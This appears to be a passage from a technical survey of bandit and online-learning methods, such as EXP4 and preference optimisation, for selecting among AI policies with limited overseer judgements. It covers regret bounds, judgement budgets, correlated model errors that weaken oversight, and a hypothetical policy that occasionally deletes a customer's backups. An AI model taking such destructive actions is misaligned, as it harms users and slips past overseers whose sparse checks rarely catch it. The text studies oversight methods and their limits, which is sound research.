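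Regret can be much lower when losses come from a fixed distribution and the good candidates choose similar actions. A second algorithm by Krishnamurthy and colleagues works in stages, discarding candidates that are clearly worse than the best. As the remaining candidates narrow to a small range of actions, each observed loss gives information about more of them. In the best case, regret is of order √(T ln N) + (ln N)/h up to logarithmic factors, so the bandwidth h no longer affects the part that grows with √T. Here agreement develops during learning, even if the original candidates disagree widely.

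Blurring is harder to apply to text. For actions with d coordinates, κ grows like h^(−d), so with h = 0.1 and ten coordinates it is about ten billion. The embedding vectors that represent a text's meaning usually have hundreds. Losses can also jump between neighbouring texts, since adding the word "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

One could instead spread each answer's probability evenly over its paraphrases. If there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers and each has 10³⁰ paraphrases, κ is 10⁴⁷⁰ relative to a uniform distribution over all answers. S could still be tiny, because it cannot exceed the number of distinct meanings the candidates propose. The problem is that the uniform distribution puts nearly all its probability on gibberish.

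The crudest blur mixes every candidate with the same common distribution. If each candidate keeps a fraction f of its own behaviour, S − 1 is multiplied by f. In Eldowa and colleagues' example of candidates with different favourite outputs, C is multiplied by f². But the benchmark also becomes weaker, so matching it means less. If the best candidate has an average loss of 0.2 and the common distribution has 0.5, the blurred candidate has an average loss of 0.47 when f = 0.1.

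### Competing with the best answers from a base distribution

Zhu and Mineiro (2022), in *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret*, drop the list of candidates and use a more demanding benchmark. Given a base distribution that the learner can sample from, the benchmark in each round is the lowest expected loss of any distribution that gives no output more than 1/h times its base probability.

With h = 0.01, this is roughly the average loss of the best 1% of base samples. If one base sample in 50 is perfect, the benchmark's loss is 0. If only one in 1,000 is perfect and the rest have a loss of 1, a permitted distribution can give the perfect answer at most 10% of the time, so the benchmark's loss is 0.9. The learner can compete with this benchmark because it doesn't have to find answers that the base distribution almost never gives. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), which presents the same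 results, calls this a "no needle in the haystack" principle.

Zhu and Mineiro's algorithm, SmoothIGW, uses a regression model that predicts the loss of any output. In each round it:

1. finds the output with the lowest predicted loss;
2. draws another output from the base distribution;
3. uses the second output with probability 1/(1 + hγg), where g is how much higher its predicted loss is and γ controls exploration, and otherwise uses the first;
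4. updates the regression model with the observed loss.

Regret is at most √(4TR/h), where R is the regression model's total squared error beyond that of the best function in some known class. For a finite class, a suitable method keeps R on the order of the logarithm of the class's size. With h = 0.01, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 40,000R rounds.

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that some function in the class gives the true average loss of every output for every prompt. EXP4 does not need this assumption because it scores candidates directly and never predicts the loss of an answer nobody has judged.

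The experiments used problems much simpler than writing text. On five regression datasets, recast as tasks of choosing a number between 0 and 1, a linear version of the algorithm had lower loss than an earlier method on four and about the same on the fifth. On 10,025 cartoon captions with known average ratings, it performed about as well as the best earlier method. Neither experiment tests what happens when good outputs are very rare. Zhu and Mineiro point out that their benchmark can then be far worse than the best output, even in problems that are easy for specialised algorithms. For instance, if losses are a linear function of known features, a learner can work out that one unusual output is good without finding it by chance.

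### Keeping candidates near a reference model

For language models, the natural base distribution is a model that already writes sensible answers. Let π_ref be this reference model, and suppose that no candidate gives any answer more than B times the reference's probability:

πᵢ(a) ≤ B π_ref(a) for every candidate i and answer a.

The smallest B for which this holds is called the coverage coefficient. The highest probability that any candidate gives an answer, m(a), is then also at most B π_ref(a). Adding up over all answers gives

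S = Σₐ m(a) ≤ B Σₐ π_ref(a) = B,

so EXP4 has regret of at most √(2BT ln N), whatever the losses and however many answers are possible. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' κ plays the same role, with their base measure as the reference.

S is the lowest coverage coefficient B that any reference can have. To reach it, the reference must give each answer probability m(a)/S, which is the distribution that McMahan and Streeter added to their candidates as e₀. Any other reference makes B larger than S, sometimes far larger. For example, ten fine-tuned models have an S of at most 10, but B can be far larger if the base model is the reference and the fine-tuned models often write answers that it would almost never write.

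If the candidates also never fall below 1/B times the reference's probability, the capacity can be far smaller than B. The variance of the candidates' probabilities around their mixture is at most their variance around the reference, and the mixture is at least π_ref/B. These two facts and the limits on the ratio of candidate to reference probabilities give C ≤ (B − 1)². With B = 1.1, S − 1 is at most 0.1 and C is at most 0.01.

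The limit applies to the whole answer, whose ratio is the product of the ratios for each token. Over 1,000 tokens, a per-token limit of 1.001 allows a whole-answer ratio of about 2.7, and a per-token limit of 1.01 allows a ratio of about 21,000.

Limiting the average KL divergence, which is common in training, does not limit S. Suppose a billion candidates each follow the reference 99% of the time and otherwise give one fixed answer, different for each candidate, to which the reference assigns a probability of one in ten billion. Each candidate's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.17 nats, but S is about ten million.

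The learner can bound the ratio directly by filtering each candidate's answers. It draws an answer a from candidate πᵢ and keeps it with probability min(1, B π_ref(a)/πᵢ(a)). If it rejects the answer, it draws a replacement from the reference. The filtered candidate's ratio is at most B + 1, so S is also at most B + 1. Filtering changes the candidate's expected loss by at most the share of answers replaced, which the learner can measure without any judgements.

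Some training methods limit the ratio automatically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward) − β · (KL divergence from the reference).

The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference, π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(R(a)/β), where R is the estimated reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The next table shows the consequences for candidates tilted by different reward estimates.

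| β | S is at most | C is at most | Largest possible improvement in average loss over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 19 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 22,000 | 0.99 |

The last column shows the drawback of anchoring, which is that a strict limit may exclude the candidates worth finding. With β = 10, deploying the reference would give an average regret of at most 0.025, so a bound is useful only if it guarantees less than that. With β = 0.1, candidates can differ greatly from the reference, but the limit on S is too high to help unless there are more than 22,000 candidates.

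### Exploring beyond the reference

A loose anchor also causes trouble for the usual training algorithms. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study a learner that shows an overseer two answers and observes only which one the overseer prefers. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a fixed reward and the overseer prefers an answer with reward r₁ to one with reward r₂ with probability e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

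A standard method, online direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on these comparisons without a separate reward model, then draws the next pair of answers from the updated model. Xie and colleagues prove that this method can fail even with only two possible answers. If the reference gives the better answer a tiny probability, the learner has a constant chance of remaining at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds with β = 0.02, 134,000 with β = 0.01 and 36 billion with β = 0.005.

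Their algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the algorithm compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference, then retrains the model on all the comparisons so far. The extra term rewards the model for lowering the probability of the reference's answers, which pushes it towards answers the reference seldom gives. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy with a manageable number of comparisons, even if the reference covers good answers poorly. The proof requires the policies to satisfy a condition on how hard exploration is, so it doesn't show that an arbitrary set of answers is easy to search. In a small experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

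### Logarithmic and constant regret

Later work obtains much faster rates by measuring regret with the KL penalty included. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) describes results by Zhao and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 in which this regret grows only with log T. Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that a greedy learner, which explores only through the randomness of its current policy, achieves the same rate. According to Kang, follow-up papers in 2026 found that coverage can improve during training and that similarly fast rates can hold when preferences are cyclic.

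The KL penalty reduces the regret caused by small reward errors. The best policy for the penalised objective is the reference policy tilted by the true reward, and the learner uses the reference policy tilted by its estimate of the reward. The penalised regret equals β times the KL divergence of the learner's policy from the best one, so a reward error of δ causes regret of order δ²/β. If errors shrink like 1/√t, the regret in round t shrinks like 1/t, and the total over T rounds grows like log T. In ordinary bandit problems, the regret in a round is typically proportional to δ, so the total grows like √T.

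Kang's own result concerns a different measure, temperature-zero regret, which is the gap between the highest true reward and the true reward of the answer with the highest estimated reward. The answers that the policy samples during training don't count toward it.

Suppose two answers have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference gives each answer half the time, and β is 1/3. The table shows the regret in one round for three estimates of the difference in reward.

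| Estimated difference | Share of worse answers | Ordinary regret | KL-regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 57% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.3% | 0.083 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 4.7% | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |

Kang attributes the logarithmic regret that remains after the learner has found the best answer entirely to the randomness of the policy. The second and third rows suggest, more narrowly, that it comes from misjudging how much better that answer is. The benchmark for KL-regularised regret is also random, so this regret disappears when the estimate is exact. Ordinary regret never disappears in this example, because even the optimal policy gives the worse answer 4.7% of the time. An overseer who deploys the sampled policy should therefore look at ordinary regret as well.

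Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long the run lasts. The theorem assumes that each prompt has a single best answer, better than every other by at least a fixed gap, and that the class of reward functions contains the true one and is not too large. Under these assumptions, the probability that the learner chooses the wrong top answer falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

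The constant can be very large. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, the overseer compares pairs, and about 1,000 reward functions are enough to approximate the class. Suppose also that the smallest increase in prediction error that reveals a wrong top answer is 0.1. Kang's formula gives a regret bound of about 2.4 billion times the largest reward gap. For pairs, Kang's bound grows with the fourth power of the limit on the ratio to the reference, whereas the EXP4 bound grows with the square root of B.

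In Kang's simulation, regret at temperature zero stopped growing after about 100 rounds, far sooner than the theorem guarantees. But the simulation had only six possible answers, and the reference gave them equal probability, so no answer was hard to find. Finding the top-ranked answer was also trivial, whereas a language model would have to search an enormous number of strings.

### What the faster rates assume

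| Method | Prompts | Judgements | What the learner competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP4 with anchored candidates | Any sequence | Any losses between 0 and 1 | The best candidate on the list |
| Zhu and Mineiro | Any sequence | A function in a known class gives the average losses | The best distribution within a ratio of 1/h to the base |
| Xie and colleagues | Drawn from one distribution | Bradley–Terry comparisons with a fixed reward | The best policy under the KL penalty |
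| Kang | Drawn from one distribution | As above, with the reward in a known class and a clear best answer | The single best answer |

Grouping makes one assumption beyond those in the first row, that losses within a group are similar. The other rows assume that judgements follow a stable pattern that the learner can model. An overseer who becomes stricter halfway through, or who starts to notice a kind of error they had missed before, breaks the assumption of a fixed reward. EXP4's guarantee still holds after such changes, because it compares every candidate on whatever losses the overseer assigns.

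A regret bound that assumes prompts come from a single distribution does not apply when what people ask changes. Christiano wanted an online guarantee for this reason.

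## How many judged answers would a guarantee cost?

EXP4 learns from one judgement per round, so its regret bound also sets a price in judged answers. Eldowa and colleagues bound the total regret by 2 max(√(eCT ln N), ln N), where C is the chi-squared capacity. Dividing by T and solving for T shows that average regret stays below a tolerance ε once the overseer has judged

T ≥ 4eC ln N / ε²

answers, where 4e is about 10.9. T must also be at least 2 ln N / ε, but this matters only when ε is more than about five times C.

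| Number of candidates | C | Judged answers for ε = 0.1 | Judged answers for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 485 million (ln N = 20) | 0.01 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 485 million | 1 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 485 million | 1,000 | 22 million | 2.2 billion |
| Ten | 0.1 | 250 | 25,000 |
| Ten | 9 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

Eldowa and colleagues don't state such a budget. The formula, the table and the comparison with blind choice that follows are calculated from their theorem, not measured on real models.

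At one minute per answer, 22,000 judgements would take one person about nine working weeks. The 2.2 billion in the third row would take more than 4,000 years without a break. The number of candidates matters much less than the capacity C. Ten candidates at C = 0.1 need about as many judgements as 485 million at C = 0.01.

Some of these figures could be lower. If the overseer knows the horizon and the capacity in advance, the smaller constant from the fixed-rate proof cuts most of them by a factor of almost four. With ten candidates that always disagree, the older bound based on S gives the guarantee for ε = 0.01 with about 460,000 judgements instead of 2.3 million. The low-capacity rows are optimistic for long answers, though, because even neighbouring checkpoints of one model may then have a capacity close to 1.

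### What blind choice already guarantees

An overseer could also judge no answers and follow one arbitrary candidate throughout. The average regret would then be at most d, the largest total variation distance between any two candidates. For two candidates, the capacity C is at least d². A larger set has at least the capacity of any pair in it, because all the weight can go to that pair. So d, and therefore the average regret, is at most √C.

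With C = 0.01 this is 0.1, so the 400 judgements in the first row of the table give no better guarantee than a blind choice. Once C reaches 1, a blind choice has no guarantee.

Suppose d is as large as it can be, √C. The learning bound is lower than the blind one when

2√(eC ln N / T) < √C.

C cancels, leaving T > 4e ln N. That is 8 judged answers for two candidates, 25 for ten and about 220 for 485 million. (If C is below about 0.03, the separate ln N term in the theorem delays the crossing to roughly 2(ln N)/√C. With C = 0.0001 and 485 million candidates, this is about 4,000 answers.)

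By the same calculation, reducing regret to a fraction f of the blind guarantee takes 4e ln N / f² judgements. With ln N = 20, reaching a tenth of the blind guarantee takes 22,000 judgements for any C above about 0.0003. Similarity between the policies reduces the number of judgements needed to reach a fixed tolerance, but not the number needed to improve on blind choice by a given proportion.

When d is well below √C, blind choice is harder to beat because the learner needs more than 4eC ln N / d² judged answers. For two candidates with d = 0.01, learning beats blind choice after about 140 answers if one gives two outputs probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 and the other reverses them. The separate ln N term determines that number. With the same d, it takes about 750 answers if one candidate always gives the same output and the other gives it 99% of the time. It took 75,000 for the 1,000 candidates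 with different favourite outputs, which also had d = 0.01.

### Rounds that need no judgement

If all the candidates have the same distribution in a round, πᵢ(a) = p(a) for every candidate, and EXP4's estimate πᵢ(a)ℓ(a)/p(a) equals the observed loss ℓ(a). After rescaling, the weights are the same as before, so the overseer can skip the judgement without adding any regret.

This saves more than one might expect. Suppose the candidates disagree on a fraction ρ of prompts, with capacity C each time, and agree exactly on the rest. The capacities then add up to ρCT, and, ignoring terms that don't grow with T, the learner needs

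- 4eρC ln N / ε² prompts, and
- 4eρ²C ln N / ε² judgements.

The factor ρ appears twice in the second formula because agreement lowers the regret and also reduces the number of rounds the overseer has to judge. For ten candidates with C = 9, ε = 0.01 and disagreement on a tenth of prompts, the overseer judges about 23,000 of 225,000 answers. If the candidates disagreed on every prompt, the overseer would judge about 2.3 million.

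Exact agreement is realistic only for short outputs, or for deterministic candidates whose equivalent answers the learner has grouped together. Two different models that sample long answers will almost never have identical distributions. The overseer can still skip rounds where the candidates nearly agree, and each skipped round adds to the regret at most the largest total variation distance between two candidates in that round.

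A learner can also request judgments more often when the candidates disagree more. *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that follows one of k image classifiers on each image and then decides whether to request the correct label. For each label that might be correct, its algorithm, Model Picker, computes the variance of the classifiers' losses under their current weights. It requests the label with probability equal to the largest of these variances, subject to a small minimum that falls over time and applies only when the classifiers disagree. If classifiers with 90% of the weight predict "cat" and the rest predict "dog", the probability is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. It is 25% for an even split and zero if all the classifiers agree.

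Model Picker's expected regret over T rounds with k classifiers is at most 2√(2T ln k), the same order as for a learner that sees every label. If at least two classifiers disagree in every round, it uses at most about 5√(T ln k) labels plus twice the number of mistakes the best classifier makes. For ten classifiers, 100,000 images and a best classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is about 12,400 labels. In an experiment on ImageNet, a standard image collection, Model Picker needed labels for 13% of the images to identify the best of 102 models with 90% confidence.

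*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) derives the lowest probability of asking that preserves the standard regret bound for yes-or-no predictions. When the learning rate is small, this probability is close to 4x(1 − x), where x is the weighted share of candidates that say yes. That gives 100% for an even split, 36% for a 90–10 split and 4% for a 99–1 split. Model Picker uses a quarter of this probability on yes-or-no questions, but the constant in its regret bound is four times as large.

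When one candidate beats the others by at least Δ on average in every round, Castro and colleagues' learner asks for roughly √T/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithms. But they also cite a 2005 result that, in the worst case, any learner using m labels has regret of order T√(ln(N − 1)/m). Keeping worst-case regret at order √T therefore requires a number of labels proportional to T.

Unlike EXP4, both methods need a correct label, which reveals the loss of every classifier at once. The overseer can use them for verdicts, multiple-choice questions and problems with a known answer. A score for one essay doesn't directly reveal how good a different essay is. For free text, the theory behind EXP4 supports skipping unanimous rounds, but neither paper proves that the overseer can safely judge only 9% of the rounds with a 90–10 split.

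### Judging a random fraction

Christiano described another way to reduce the number of judgments in his 2018 exchange with Wei Dai. The overseer judges only a random fraction x of decisions, which multiplies the regret bound by 1/x. The learner runs its algorithm only on the judged decisions. Because these are a random sample, the total regret over all decisions is on average 1/x times the regret on the sample.

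The factor 1/x compares the whole run with the judged part of it. Compared with judging everything, the increase is smaller. If the bound for n judged rounds is B√n, where B collects the other factors, then judging xT out of T decisions gives a total of

(1/x) · B√(xT) = B√(T/x),

which is only 1/√x times the bound for judging all T. The average regret is B/√(xT), so it depends on the number of judged answers and not on how many answers the model gives. The 22,000 judgements in the table guarantee an average regret of 0.01 whether they cover the whole run or one answer in a hundred from a run of 2.2 million. The total regret is 100 times as large in the longer run.

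The two schemes can produce very different results from the same number of judgements. Suppose ten deterministic candidates agree on 99% of a million prompts and give ten different answers to each of the other 10,000.

| Which answers the overseer judges | Judgements | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 |
| A random 1% of all answers | 10,000 | 0.016 |
| All answers to disputed prompts | 10,000 | 0.0015 |

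The random sample contains only about 100 disputed prompts, so its bound is worse than the guarantee available without judging any prompts. An overseer who can make fewer than 10,000 judgements could combine the schemes by judging a random fraction of the disputed prompts.

Random sampling works only if nobody can predict which answers the overseer will judge. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that asks for feedback at fixed intervals. An adversary could send one kind of prompt in those rounds and an unrelated kind in the others, making regret grow in proportion to T.

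An overseer can also get more from each judgement by comparing the candidates' answers before the learner commits to one. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner may ask k times which of n options is best, and it receives feedback only in those rounds. Its regret is at most

2 · min( T√(2 ln n / k), T² ln n / k² ).

The first term has the usual form for k judged rounds. The second term is lower when k is large, because the learner picks the best option in every round it queries, which offsets losses in other rounds. With ten options, 100,000 rounds and 10,000 queries, the bound falls from about 4,300 to 460. Each query is much more work for the overseer, who must examine all ten answers.

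### The computing bill

EXP4 needs the probability of each judged answer under every candidate. A language model can calculate the probability of an existing text faster than it can write one of the same length, because it processes all the tokens in parallel. With thirty candidates and C = 0.1, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes about 37,000 judged answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that means scoring about 1.1 billion tokens across the thirty candidates, which is feasible for an organisation with access to the models' probabilities.

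With 485 million candidates, the first row of the table would require more than 10 trillion scored answers. The number of judgements stays low because it grows with the logarithm of N, but the computation grows in proportion to N. If the set contained every possible setting of a network's parameters, the learner could not even store a weight for each candidate.

The two ways of saving judgements also differ in how much computation they need. Random sampling requires scoring only the judged answers. To find disputed prompts, the learner has to consult every candidate on every prompt, including the many that turn out to need no judgement. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in model evaluation, where the computation needed to choose which labels to acquire is a significant barrier. Its remedies reduce the computation needed to train a surrogate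 model and to make predictions with the surrogate and the model under test.

Consulting only some of the candidates in each round does not necessarily save computation overall. Kale's algorithm divides the N candidates into groups of M. In each round it draws one group according to the weights, follows a candidate from that group and updates only that group. If each group proposes at most s different answers, his variance calculation gives (N/M)s in place of s. The learner then needs N/M times as many judgements but scores only M candidates for each one instead of N, so the total amount of scoring stays the same. With 1,000 candidates in groups of 50, the overseer would judge 20 times as many answers. Groups of similar candidates could do better, since s would be smaller. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, find the same factor N/M under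 the square root in the version of the problem without bandit feedback.

### Methods that do not list the candidates

A learner can handle an exponentially large class of policies by assuming that the losses have a simple structure. This is the usual approach in model routing, where a router sends each prompt to one of several language models and the candidate policies are routing rules. With six models and 1,000 types of prompt, there are 6¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules, far too many for EXP4 to list.

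Wei and colleagues represent each prompt by d numbers and assume that a model's expected reward is a linear function of them. The learner fits one linear regression per model, so their main experiment, with six models and d = 40, involves estimating 240 coefficients. Together these define a rule for routing any prompt. Their regret bound is of order dT√(K/m), up to logarithms, where K is the number of models and m the number of judged answers. Unlike EXP4's bound, this one depends on the linear assumption being right.

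*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) also relies on regression. Its routing bound includes the regression method's prediction error, which for linear regression grows only as d log(T/d). *Contextual Active Model Selection* (2022) extends its regret and label bounds to infinite sets of policies, provided they have finite VC dimension, a measure of how many decision patterns a set of rules can produce. A finite VC dimension can keep the number of labels manageable, but it doesn't by itself give a fast way to search the set.

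### Experiments with language models

Wei and colleagues tested their routers on Nectar, a collection of prompts with answers from several older models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had judged the answers. No model gave the best answer to more than a third of the prompts, so a good router could improve on any single model.

Their bandit router favours models with high predicted rewards or uncertain predictions. Once it has used a model a certain number of times, it requests a judgement of one of that model's past answers. It picks the prompt that reduces the regression's uncertainty most, which is generally one unlike those already judged. A second router receives the scores of all six models each time it requests a judgement. The table shows total regret after 60,000 prompts, averaged over five runs.

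| Prompts with feedback | One answer judged per prompt | All six answers judged per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 74 |

The bandit router's average regret fell from about 0.06 per prompt to 0.026 as its budget rose from 1,000 to 20,000 judgements. This was a 2.3-fold reduction, compared with the 4.5-fold reduction predicted by the theoretical rate. Choosing past prompts carefully helped, since a version that could ask only about the current prompt had a higher total regret of 2,091 with 20,000 judgements.

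Judging all six answers to 1,000 prompts took 6,000 scores and left a regret of 673. Judging one answer to each of 20,000 prompts took more than three times as many scores and left more than twice the regret. In this experiment at least, an overseer with a fixed budget would have done better to compare all the models on fewer prompts.

These figures don't test the capacity bound. The router updates only the regression of the model that wrote the judged answer, even if another model would have written the same thing, so agreement between models doesn't reduce the number of judged answers it needs. Its regret is also measured against the best model for each prompt according to the linear theory, which is a tougher benchmark than the one for EXP4, the best policy on a fixed list.

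Other routing experiments also treat the models as separate arms. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) tests routing among four models on four tasks and notes that three earlier studies used two, four and six models. If the models were the only policies, the number of candidates would hardly affect the label budget, since the logarithm of six is 1.8. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) chooses among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A cheaper model, Llama 3.1 70B, answers the same questions, and its correctness is used as a sign of how hard each question is. This helps the learner distinguish a weak model from a run of hard questions.

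The clearest evidence that using disagreement can reduce the number of judgements needed for language models comes from a different task, picking one model for a fixed collection of prompts. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) proposes Select-LLM, which needs the models' answers but not their probabilities. It keeps a weight on each model and asks a person for a reference answer to the prompt on which the highly weighted models' answers are least alike. Then it multiplies each model's weight by exp(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the model's answer and the reference and τ controls the size of the update. EXP4 uses the same kind of exponential update, but in Select-LLM one reference answer scores every model.

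Across 23 datasets and 156 models, Select-LLM identified the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative. The smallest reduction was on Russian–English translation and the largest on news summaries. The experiments used stored model outputs scored against existing references, so they don't cover human preferences or unreliable judges.

Select-LLM also has no theoretical guarantee, and its bad runs can be worse than those of random sampling when the budget is small. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the budget where Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of runs, the model it chose in the worst 5% of runs scored at least 14.4% below the best one, compared with 2.4% when prompts were chosen at random. At the slightly larger budget where it found the best model in 80% of runs, its gap fell to 2.2%.

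## What does low regret among similar policies fail to show?

The loss that users experience has two parts:

learner's loss = best candidate's loss + regret.

The bounds limit only the learner's regret, not the loss of the best candidate. Suppose ten candidates each invent a source in 30% of their answers, and the overseer gives those answers a loss of 1 and all others a loss of 0. Every candidate then has an average loss of 0.3, and so does the learner, so its regret is zero even before the overseer has judged any answers.

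When candidate policies agree closely, a fault that is common in one is common in all of them. On any prompt, two candidates' probabilities of a given fault differ by at most √C, where C is the capacity. If C is 0.01 and one candidate invents a source 30% of the time on some prompt, every other candidate does so at least 20% of the time on that prompt.

### How often models make the same mistake

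Even models that differ too much to have a small capacity as a group share many faults. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. Pairs of accurate models also matched more often, even after the analysis controlled for company and architecture.

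Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Their measure uses the models' probabilities to calculate how often two models would agree, then compares that rate with the rate for independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group.

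Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate this, because some wrong options attract all models and some models favour particular letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether 24 models' errors cluster across questions, as they would if several questions required the same missing knowledge. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali corrected for this, only a marginal pattern remained. So two models that miss the same question don't necessarily lack the same knowledge.

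Different language models' errors are correlated even on questions that aren't multiple choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

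For a learner choosing among models, the most relevant number is how often they all fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a method that outputs one of the models' answers, as EXP4 does, cannot be right on a question they all get wrong. In a pool of 67 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark (5.2%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). Every model also failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options, as graded by a panel of language models.

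Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the first two err independently. If the third is wrong only when exactly one of the first two is wrong, the three never fail together. If it is wrong only when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. Every pairwise correlation is zero in both cases. On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of 2.1%, less than half the observed rate.

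An overseer can still detect a shared fault without additional judgements, because the recorded losses are for the answers the learner gave. After 10,000 judged answers, the average recorded loss is within 0.014 of the learner's average expected loss with at least 95% probability, even if the prompts keep changing. An overseer who reports regret below 0.01 can report this average too. If it is 0.3, the candidates are the problem, and more learning won't help. This works only if the overseer recognises the fault.

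### Narrow and wide candidate sets

The remedy for a shared fault is to add candidates that don't have it, but this makes the search more expensive. Suppose one set contains ten neighbouring checkpoints with a capacity of 0.01, and the best of them has a loss of 0.30. Another contains 100 varied models that give 20 different answers to each prompt, so S is 20, and the best has a loss of 0.10. Adding the regret bound for a known horizon to the best candidate's loss gives a limit on the learner's loss:

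| Judged answers | Narrow set | Wide set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The wide set has the better guarantee after about 4,400 judged answers. Before that, the narrow set does, although its guarantee is for a model that fails 30% of the time.

A compromise is to add one different model to the ten checkpoints. If it has a loss of 0.10 and never gives the same answer as they do, the capacity rises only from 0.01 to 1.01. After 10,000 judged answers, the upper limit on the learner's loss is then 0.13, lower than for either of the original sets. The learner has to explore much more when many candidates all differ from one another, which adding one good model doesn't cause.

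The overseer has to choose the outsider without knowing which mistakes it will make. How similar two models' answers are in meaning seems to be a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how often pairs of these models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After a correction for chance, the shared-error score was 0.141 for pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant pairs.

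A measure based on file compression did better. Two texts are close on this measure if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Tieman and Markou also subtracted the part of this closeness that scrambled versions of the texts could explain. The shared-error score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. The association is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou's chance correction discounts wrong answers that attract most models, which are the ones an overseer should worry about.

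Different mistakes are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved most on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the models' accuracy gap.

Adding models does not automatically add a better policy. For 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks, Chen found that the best single model was right 92.3% of the time, while choosing the best model for each question would have raised this to 96.7%. A simple learned router closed 9% of this gap, with an interval that included zero, and three more powerful routers closed none of it. A good policy existed among the possible routing rules, but the prompts contained too little information for the routers to find it.

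### A deviation once in 10,000 rounds

Policies that agree on average can still have rare, dangerous disagreements. Suppose ten deterministic policies always give the same answer, except that once in 10,000 rounds one of them issues a command that deletes a customer's backups. The capacity is 1 in those rounds and 0 in all others, for an average of 0.0001. Over a million rounds, the bound that Eldowa and colleagues prove for changing advice limits total regret to about 55, or 0.00005 per round.

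This figure is low because the deviation is rare, not because the learner has learned to avoid it. Rounds in which the candidates agree don't change EXP4's weights, so at the first deviation, after some 10,000 judged answers, it still follows candidate 10 with probability 1/10, as in the first round.

EXP4 also learns nothing if it chooses the usual answer and that answer has no loss, because every candidate's estimated loss is then zero. If the usual answer has a loss of 0.1, the other nine candidates get an estimated loss of about 0.11 and candidate 10 gets zero, so the dangerous candidate gains weight. EXP4 can learn that deleting backups is bad only by deleting some, which is almost certain to happen in a million rounds because they contain about 100 deviations.

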